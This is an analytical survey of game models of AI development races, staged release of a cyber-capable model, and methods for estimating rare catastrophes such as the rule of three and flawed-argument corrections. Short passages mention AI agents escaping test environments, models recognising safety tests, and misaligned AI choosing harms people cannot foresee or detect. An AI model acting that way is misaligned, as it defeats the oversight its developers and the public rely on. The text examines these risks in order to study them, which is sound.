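Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, rather than committing to one, and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In their example with plans A and B, described in the first section, the defender can either split the defence or guard heavily against B. The worst case for both options is that the attacker can test plan B in advance. Splitting the defence then leaves fewer expected deaths, so Brown and Cox would choose that option.

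An adversarial risk analyst would estimate the probability that the attacker can test plan B. If it is 10%, guarding heavily against B leaves 72,000 expected deaths and splitting the defence leaves about 122,000, so the analyst would guard heavily against B. Splitting is better only if the probability is above 62.5%. A defender with good intelligence about the attacker can save many lives by using such an estimate, but one who is guessing has more reason to split the defence.

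## Game models of AI developers

The attackers and defenders in a security game take the available technology as given, but AI developers, who compete with one another, decide what that technology will be. Researchers have modelled two of the developers' decisions in some detail: how much safety to give up to win a race, and when to release a model that both attackers and defenders can use.

### Giving up safety to win

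*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

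A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

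Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, which means that capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
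| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model, and lower enmity never makes it worse. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams that know nothing have neither reason. At *e* = 1, a leader only 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70% risk of disaster.

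However, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

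*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar payoff for two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. In both models, the temptation to cut safety depends on how much worse second place is than first.

### Why unsafe habits spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models which habits spread when teams copy whoever is doing best. A safe team needs *W* rounds of work to win a prize *B*. An unsafe team works *s* times as fast, but loses everything with probability *p*. Teams that finish together split the prize. The model also includes small profits in each round, a cost of safety and a chance that someone exposes unsafe work, but these hardly matter if the prize is large enough.

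Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round. Two safe teams each average *B*/(2*W*). An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize in *W*/*s* rounds if it avoids disaster, for an average of (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W*, and the safe team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams each average half as much as the lone unsafe one. Dividing everything by *B*/(2*W*) gives a simple table of a team's own payoffs:

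| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*) |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

In a large population split evenly between safe and unsafe teams, where each team races a random opponent, safe teams have an average payoff of (1 + 0)/2 and unsafe teams 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2. If the safe teams' average is higher, a single safe team is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a single unsafe team is to convert a safe one. Game theorists call safety risk-dominant in this case, which occurs when 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

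With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. When *p* is between them, the teams would all be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. At *p* = 0.6, for example, the table gives a safe team 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team gets 1.2 and 0.6. A team therefore gains by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but when both are unsafe, each gets 0.6 instead of 1. Below 0.33, the teams do best if they all take the risk. Above 0.78, both the teams' joint interest and imitation favour safety.

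Exceeding the upper threshold does not guarantee safe development. Even at *p* = 0.9, a safe team facing an unsafe one gets nothing, so it has no reason to stay safe, and mutual unsafe work remains a Nash equilibrium. The formula describes where a large population of imitators would probably end up, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they may plan ahead instead of copying.

The thresholds also depend on averaging payoffs per round, which rewards a team for finishing early even if no other team is racing. If teams cared only about the total prize, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero, but safety would be risk-dominant only at risks above 2/3, however fast unsafe work was. This would widen the gap between what is best for the teams jointly and what imitation produces.

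### More rivals, longer races and harm to others

With *N* teams, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s*, while the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. When *s* = 1.5, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.94 with five. A single unsafe team beats any number of safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the two-team race on networks where a few teams have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe work was much less common on these networks than when every team could compete with every other. A regular grid, in which all teams have the same number of rivals, made almost no difference. The finding may not help much with frontier AI, because the leading developers mostly compete directly with one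 another.

If the prize is very distant, profits along the way matter more than speed, and teams can become too cautious instead. In an example from Han and colleagues, teams share a market worth 4 per round, and safety costs each safe team 1. If nobody exposes unsafe work, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones when *p* is below 0.5. But starting safe and then copying the rival is risk-dominant from *p* = 0.25. Between these values, imitation makes teams more cautious than is profitable, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should then encourage risk-taking.

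That advice is based on a measure of social welfare that includes only the teams' own payoffs. Han and colleagues also examine disasters that hurt rival teams, but not ones that hurt the public. This omission matters for catastrophic risks. Suppose that in the race for a large prize, any disaster that destroyed the prize also caused public harm worth nine times as much. Joint safety would then be better for society when the risk exceeded about 3%, rather than 33%, but the teams' own incentives would not change.

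### Safety spending and a common pace

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three laboratories, using rough numerical estimates. The race runs from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ends the race for all three.

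In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow one rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, without limiting speed, would reduce the chance only to 53.6%. If just one laboratory slowed to the pace set by the joint rule, the others would slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit would be lost.

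Gan separates two reasons for racing. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of commercial leadership, and it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Removing the contest for leadership first closes over 90% of the gap between 75% and 4.1%. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first, and its average share across the two orders is 65%. In a scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, its average share is 44%.

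These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that laboratories would race that fast. The model therefore shows only what follows if laboratories race, not that they would. It also assumes that safety knowledge grows steadily with time, fast enough to cut the danger of any given model by nearly two-thirds a year, so the 51 extra months under the common rule make the final models about 80 times less dangerous. If researchers learned little without access to more capable models, a slowdown would reduce the danger much less.

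Another limitation is that each laboratory chooses one speed and keeps it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and when the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Under pacing, the leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

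Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 20% a year when both advance at full speed, and that safety research can keep up with only half that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, they give up half of that growth, but they still earn more than they would by racing if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least 10% a year. This is true even if the firms care only about their profits, since a disaster would end those too.

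Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about capabilities made the race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot punish a rival for speeding up. Such information is therefore more likely to reduce the danger if developers can see changes quickly and react to them.

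### Tests with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a version of the race online. Each player acted as a company competing with one other. In every round, safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more in the round. If both players made the same choice, each earned 2 for unsafe development or 1 for safe development. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner got a prize of 100.

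A winner who had always played unsafe then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Winners who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each. An unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − *p*) against a safe one, who gets 5.4. Safety is risk-dominant by the test Han and colleagues used when 59 + 5.4 > (121.6 + 68) × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 66%. As a rough prediction, players should therefore have been much safer when *p* was 90% than when it was 60%.

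The two groups played unsafely at almost identical rates, in what the researchers had registered in advance as their main comparison. A separate measure of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit a model of imitation to the results only by assuming a lot of random behaviour, which blurs the theory's sharp thresholds.

The researchers also found that, among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had last played safe, the effect of race position was statistically significant only if the analysis also included each player's first choice (*p* = 0.048, against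 0.113 without it). Because these analyses were exploratory, their results are better treated as hypotheses for a new experiment than as evidence about AI companies. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer can put other people at risk.

Language models are a cheaper source of players, but so far a poor one. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven models played the same game, as well as versions with three to five players. Models that could recite the rules often failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs, and rewording the task without changing the game could change their choices. The theory suggests that unsafe play should rise steadily with the number of players, but it did not, and the pattern varied from model to model. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the models may not have understood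 the game.

### When to release a model that helps both sides

If a finished model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to repair them and attackers can use it to exploit them. Capability thresholds help a developer decide whether to release such a model, but not who should get it first.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a new AI model as a Stackelberg game between a developer, defenders and attackers. The developer moves first and announces a release window. Defenders get the new model at once, and attackers get it when the window ends. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides, who then keep using the previous one.

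The attacker and defender then compete over one to three flaws for 48 rounds of a week each. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it to the flaw. Each side can take one step a week, and a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it has:

| Model | Find a flaw | Write an exploit | Work back from a patch | Write a patch | Test a patch |
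|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 12% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 12% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% | 17% | 24% | 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 31% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 37% |

No one has measured these probabilities. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to estimate them while playing five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave it benchmark results, data on how quickly attackers exploit patched flaws, and the developers' own reports on the models. The table shows the averages across the five roles.

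An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. Each use does 1 unit of damage to the defender, multiplied by the share of systems that still lack the patch, and the attacker gains the same amount. Once a patch ships, about another 11% of systems install it each week, so an attack three weeks later does about 0.67 units of damage. The developer's payoff is the defender's payoff, including small deductions for the defender's work, minus 0.05 for each week in the window when the developer keeps the model from attackers. Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week for every possible window and pick the one with the highest payoff for the developer.

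### Why a head start helps

The table makes it possible to see where the benefit comes from. A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with one week to ship the patch, gives these average times:

| Release of Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
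| Released to both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If the developer withholds the model, the attacker finishes first by about a week and a half. Releasing it to everyone speeds up both sides but doubles the attacker's lead, because the new model improves exploit writing more than any other step. If the defender gets early access, the defender finishes first but still has losses, because the patch takes about nine weeks to reach every system.

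In the main example, with two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with a public release, it improves the defender's result by 3.48 units and cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The developer loses 0.05 units per week of delay, or 1.2 in total, which leaves a net gain of 2.28. Keeping attackers on the old model for all 48 weeks would improve the defender's result by about 3.75 units, but the developer would lose 2.4, so the longer window is worse.

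Landolt and colleagues argue that when both sides get better models, the defender has to keep upgrading just to hold its position. If the two sides always have the same model, attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while the defender's result hardly changes (from −13.79 to −13.22). Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of steps, but the estimated probabilities also matter. With GPT-4o on both sides, the defender in the calculation above ships a patch about four and a half weeks before the attacker has an exploit. The attacker's lead first appears with Claude Opus 4.5. A future model that mainly improved patching could remove that lead.

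In a test using one flaw, the researchers also varied the probabilities within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement. Early access for defenders remained the best choice in 95% of 150 trials for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and in at least 80% for earlier steps. The usual best window for Mythos Preview fell to 12 weeks. These percentages are not the probability that early access is the right policy, because five roles played by one AI model may share the same errors. In the ransomware study described earlier, human experts expected much larger increases in risk than simulated ones did.

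At least one estimate looks far too low. Landolt and colleagues note that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours, but the 29% in the table implies that this takes more than three weeks on average. They found that changing this probability within the range they tested had little effect on the results, but that may not hold if the step takes only hours.

### Three assumptions about the release

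The model assumes full observability, meaning each side always knows how far the other has got. A defender who can see that an attacker has found flaw A but not flaw B will patch A first. Real defenders rarely know this, and with two equally likely flaws they would start with the wrong one half the time. Landolt and colleagues accept that the assumption makes the defender too strong, but argue that early access would still be best because its benefit comes from better tools rather than better information. That is plausible, but they did not solve a version with hidden progress, where the best early-access window could be longer or shorter.

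The model also assumes that the contest is zero-sum, so the attacker wants only to cause as much damage as possible. A criminal who wants money may ignore flaws that cost too much to exploit, and a spy may prefer to do no visible damage at all. As Landolt and colleagues point out, the assumption therefore gives an upper limit on harm. But it may exaggerate the value of waiting. If real attackers did a quarter as much damage and the benefit shrank in proportion, a 24-week window would save 0.87 units and cost 1.2, so the developer would do better with a shorter window or none.

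The most doubtful assumption is that only defenders have access during the window. An employee at a partner company could pass the model on, thieves could steal it, or a rival developer could release one just as good. If attackers have a 5% chance each week of getting an equivalent model, the chance that they still lack one after 24 weeks is only 29%, and the defenders' advantage lasts about 14 weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers for future work, so the developer in their game does not consider that delaying release may only send attackers to another developer's model.

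Modeling defenders as a single player also leaves out the differences among them. A large software company with early access can patch its own products, but a hospital running old software may get no patch or install one months late. The choice of who counts as a defender therefore matters as much as the length of the window.

### What developers did in 2026

Several events in 2026 resemble the situations in these models. In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than governments could legislate. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the essay called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

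The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI deliberately. The AI Daily Brief noted that employees of AI companies signed the letter as individuals, but the companies did not sign it. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support.

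On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of voluntary oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit speed, so in the race model every laboratory gains as much from going faster as it did before.

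Companies between the two thresholds of Han and colleagues would be expected to call for a joint slowdown while continuing to compete, because each would prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to do it alone. But companies could also act this way for other reasons. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits, and an executive gives up little by stating support. These calls are weak evidence for any of the models, because a company that wanted safety and one that wanted to hold back its rivals could make the same statement.

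The written policies are somewhat more informative. The OpenAI and Google frameworks described earlier let some safeguards depend on rivals' actions, which is close to the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival. Han and colleagues find that when one large prize dominates, this strategy spreads only if the risk is as high as it must be for unconditional safety to spread, because a rival that cuts corners from the start is already ahead by the time anyone responds.

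The models also differ on what would change developers' behaviour. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, outside auditors who told every developer how fast its rivals were advancing could make a slowdown easier to sustain. The accord's auditors do not share this information, because they report only to each developer's own board. In Gan's model, where each developer commits to one speed, audits do not slow the race. If developers agreed to share measurements of their progress, a record of which ones then slowed down would help to show which model is closer to the truth.

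Claude Mythos Preview is a real example of staged release. Before any public release, Anthropic gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in their software. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was also the first to complete a simulated multi-step break-in to a network, so the same release could have helped attackers.

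Anthropic's choice matches the model's recommendation, but Landolt and colleagues did not predict it, because they knew about Glasswing when they built the model. The Firefox result also suggests that their estimates are off. The estimated weekly chance of finding a given flaw rises by only about 40% between the two Claude models, from 22% to 31%, while Mozilla's count rose tenfold. These are different measures, but the gap is large, and a game with at most three flaws poorly represents a browser with hundreds.

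Mozilla's count also covers only the defenders' side. To find out whether early access reduced attacks, researchers would need to compare how often attackers exploited flaws in the partners' software with how often they did so in similar software whose makers had to wait for access.

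## What can be known about rare catastrophes

Researchers could measure the effect of early access because attackers exploit software flaws every week. Nobody can make a similar measurement for a pandemic started with AI help or a permanent loss of control over an AI system, since neither has happened. Analysts still have to assign such events a likelihood in a risk matrix and a payoff in a game model.

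### How far a clean record goes

A record without disasters is some evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how much. If each trial of a system has the same chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The value of *p* that makes this chance 5% is a 95% upper bound, because any larger *p* would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n* for large *n*, a result known as the rule of three.

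If an AI agent never escapes its test environment in 300 independent runs, the developer can put the chance of escape below about 1% per run. To claim a chance below 1 in a million, the developer needs 3 million runs without an escape. If the agent escapes once, the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no further escapes.

Developers can run millions of short automated tests, but even a failure rate of 1 in a million may be too high, since a service that handles a billion requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. For a catastrophe with a yearly probability, each trial lasts a year, so showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million years without a catastrophe. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years without an AI catastrophe rule out, at the same confidence level, only a yearly chance above 53%. (This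 figure is calculated exactly because 3/*n* is a poor approximation when *n* is small.) Most people would put the chance far lower, but the record is too short to justify that estimate.

The rule also assumes that future use will resemble the trials. Three million versions of one question are closer to a single trial than to 3 million independent ones. Attackers search for inputs on which a model fails, so their requests are not a random sample. When a developer replaces a model after a few months, much of the counting has to start again.

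### When most of the risk is in the tail

Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from very unlikely, very large losses. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times rarer:

| Deaths in one disaster | Average time between disasters | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 10 |
| 100 | 5 years | 20 |
| 1,000 | 25 years | 40 |
| 10,000 | 125 years | 80 |
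| 100,000 | 625 years | 160 |
| 1 million | 3,125 years | 320 |
| 10 million | 15,625 years | 640 |
| 100 million | 78,125 years | 1,280 |

The expected total is 2,550 deaths a year. An analyst with 20 years of records might see twenty of the smallest disasters, four that killed 100 people and one that killed 1,000. That averages 80 deaths a year, about a thirtieth of the true figure. The analyst could get this result without making a mistake or being especially lucky, because there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without any disaster in the bottom five rows, which account for 97% of the expected deaths.

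Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. If each tenfold increase in size made a disaster twenty times rarer instead of five, the total would be only about 20 deaths a year. The three smallest sizes would account for nearly 90% of those deaths, so past records would be a fairly good guide.

Nobody knows how the sizes of AI harms are distributed. Software and pathogens can both copy themselves, which is a reason to expect a heavy tail. Analysts can extrapolate from small disasters to large ones, but this works only if both have the same causes. The result also depends heavily on the largest disaster they include. Adding a row to the table for disasters that kill a billion people would double the total.

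### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Where there is no record, an analyst can still argue from theory that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

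P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the reader's estimate, which should be about a thousand times the report's.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

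An estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the calculation, the model or the theory behind the model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

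Ord and colleagues apply the argument to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the yearly risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion. It reached that figure in about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

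The Brookhaven safety case wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions of the same kind are harmless. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be living on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year, so the danger was small despite the error, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

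Some physicists have quoted far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. No human reasoning is reliable enough to support a number that small. Even if the chance of a flaw in the reasoning were 1 in a billion, and the chance of disaster given that flaw were also 1 in a billion, the chance of disaster through such a flaw would be 10^−18.

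An unsound argument could overstate a moderate risk as easily as understate it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, correcting almost any error can only raise it. Allowing for unsound arguments therefore barely changes an estimate like the expert panel's 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which is far enough from zero that the error could be in either direction.

The weakest part of the argument is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the reasoning fails. Ord and colleagues admit it is the hardest term to estimate. A reader who sees no way for a collider to destroy the Earth could set it at 1 in a billion, which would make the correction negligible. The argument shows that a tiny estimate deserves little trust, but not what the right number is. The argument matters most where a mechanism for disaster is plausible, as it is for AI-assisted biological attacks.

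Analysts can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed safety argument by using several independent ones. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous skill and, separately, that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that skill. But if both arguments rely on tests that the model can recognise, one flaw could invalidate both. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team try to show that there is a danger while another assesses the risk objectively, and that analysts check whether their method correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters.

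### The gap in the workbook's table

The likelihood scale that Wisakanto and colleagues built for AI risks has no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million, where level 1 ends, and 1 in a trillion, where level 0 starts. This argument matters most in that range. For a disaster that kills 500 million people or more, the risk level drops directly from 6 at likelihood level 1 to 0 at likelihood level 0.

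An assessor who puts the chance of such a disaster at 1 in a billion has to round it up to a 6 or down to a 0. The workbook's example for level 1 is the Earth being hit in a given year by an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in a billion a year for a large impact, which would fall between those two scores.

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate level 0 with perpetual motion machines and things that are provably impossible. The gap would do little harm if assessors used level 0 only for those. But someone might enter 0 for a scenario that merely seems absurd, and the scenario would then have no effect on the highest level shown in the report card.

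The formula suggests a stricter test for assigning a risk level of 0. Suppose an assessor has an argument that puts the chance of a global catastrophe below 1 in a trillion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The combined chance is about 1 in a million, on the border between likelihood levels 2 and 3, where the risk level is 6 or 7. To justify a 0, both of the 1 in 1,000 chances would have to be around 1 in a million instead, which is more confidence than almost any argument about AI deserves.

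However, a team that applied this test to every strange idea would fill its report card with 6s and 7s, and the level would no longer distinguish one system from another. Ord and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that their argument could be used to forbid dropping a pencil, by saying that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. An assessor could likewise require a plausible path to the harm before entering a scenario, and then never rate the scenario's likelihood below level 1 without something close to a proof.

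### A test case from nuclear power

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. Jackson and colleagues call the study the first large-scale use of fault trees (diagrams that work back from a failure to its causes) and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

The Reactor Safety Study (1975) put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, it put the yearly chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

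In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US commercial reactors had by then run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total, so the study's estimate implied a less than 5% chance of such an accident by that point.

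The accident at Three Mile Island also counted in the study's favour, because the study had identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk, and the accident involved both. Regulators used the method more afterwards.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. By the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and meltdowns had occurred at three plants, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the estimated rate, the expected number was 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. This is a rough test, because the study examined two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors at once, whereas floods had contributed little to the study's estimate of total risk.

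Decades of operation have tested the study's estimate for meltdowns, but not its estimate that an accident would quickly kill 1,000 people about once in 100 million reactor-years. No such accident has happened, but by the rule of three, we can conclude from 14,500 reactor-years without one only that the chance is below about 1 in 4,800 per reactor-year. The estimate for mass deaths therefore still depends almost entirely on the analysts' reasoning.

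AI is harder to assess, partly because it lacks parts with known failure rates. Jackson and colleagues note that the traditional method also assumes analysts can identify most of the ways a system could fail, which is a poor assumption for a language model that people use for almost anything. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling an advanced AI system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. If experienced engineers understated their uncertainty about reactors, AI assessors should expect to understate theirs by more.

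### Games need the same numbers

Game models also depend on guesses about losses. In the earlier example with one guard and two targets, the losses were 10 and 4, so the guard spent 5/7 of the time (71%) at the first target.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 successful attacks on the second target causes a catastrophe that adds 10,000 to the defender's loss, and the attacker still gains whatever the defender loses. The average loss there rises from 4 to 14, and the guard should spend only 42% of the time at the first target. If the figure is 1 in 100, the average loss is 104 and the guard's share falls to 9%. The best plan therefore depends on how often attacks cause a catastrophe, which neither side may ever have observed. The race models also depend on a chance of catastrophe that may never have been observed.

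Overlooking an option can increase the loss even more. Suppose the losses are 10 and 4 again, but there is a third target worth 20 that the defender has not thought of. The attacker strikes it and the defender loses 20. A defender who knew about the third target would guard it two-thirds of the time and the target worth 10 otherwise, for an expected loss of 6.7.

Hazards missing from a risk matrix cause trouble too, but an accident that nobody foresaw is no more likely because nobody foresaw it. An intelligent opponent may choose an option for exactly that reason. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, raise this possibility for misaligned AI systems, which might prefer harmful actions that people have not imagined and so cannot detect. (This is Carson Ezell, not the Ezell who debated terrorism models with Brown and Cox.)

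### Inventing disasters and pricing them

As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose systematically imagining more disasters. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that God alone knows. The aim is to imagine events in the third group before they happen.

One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the expected loss to its total, publishes the story and the estimates, and repeats the process with a new story. If the imagined scenarios have a combined expected loss of $500 million a year, and an analyst who relied on history would have thought of only a fifth of that risk, the analyst's estimate is $400 million a year too low.

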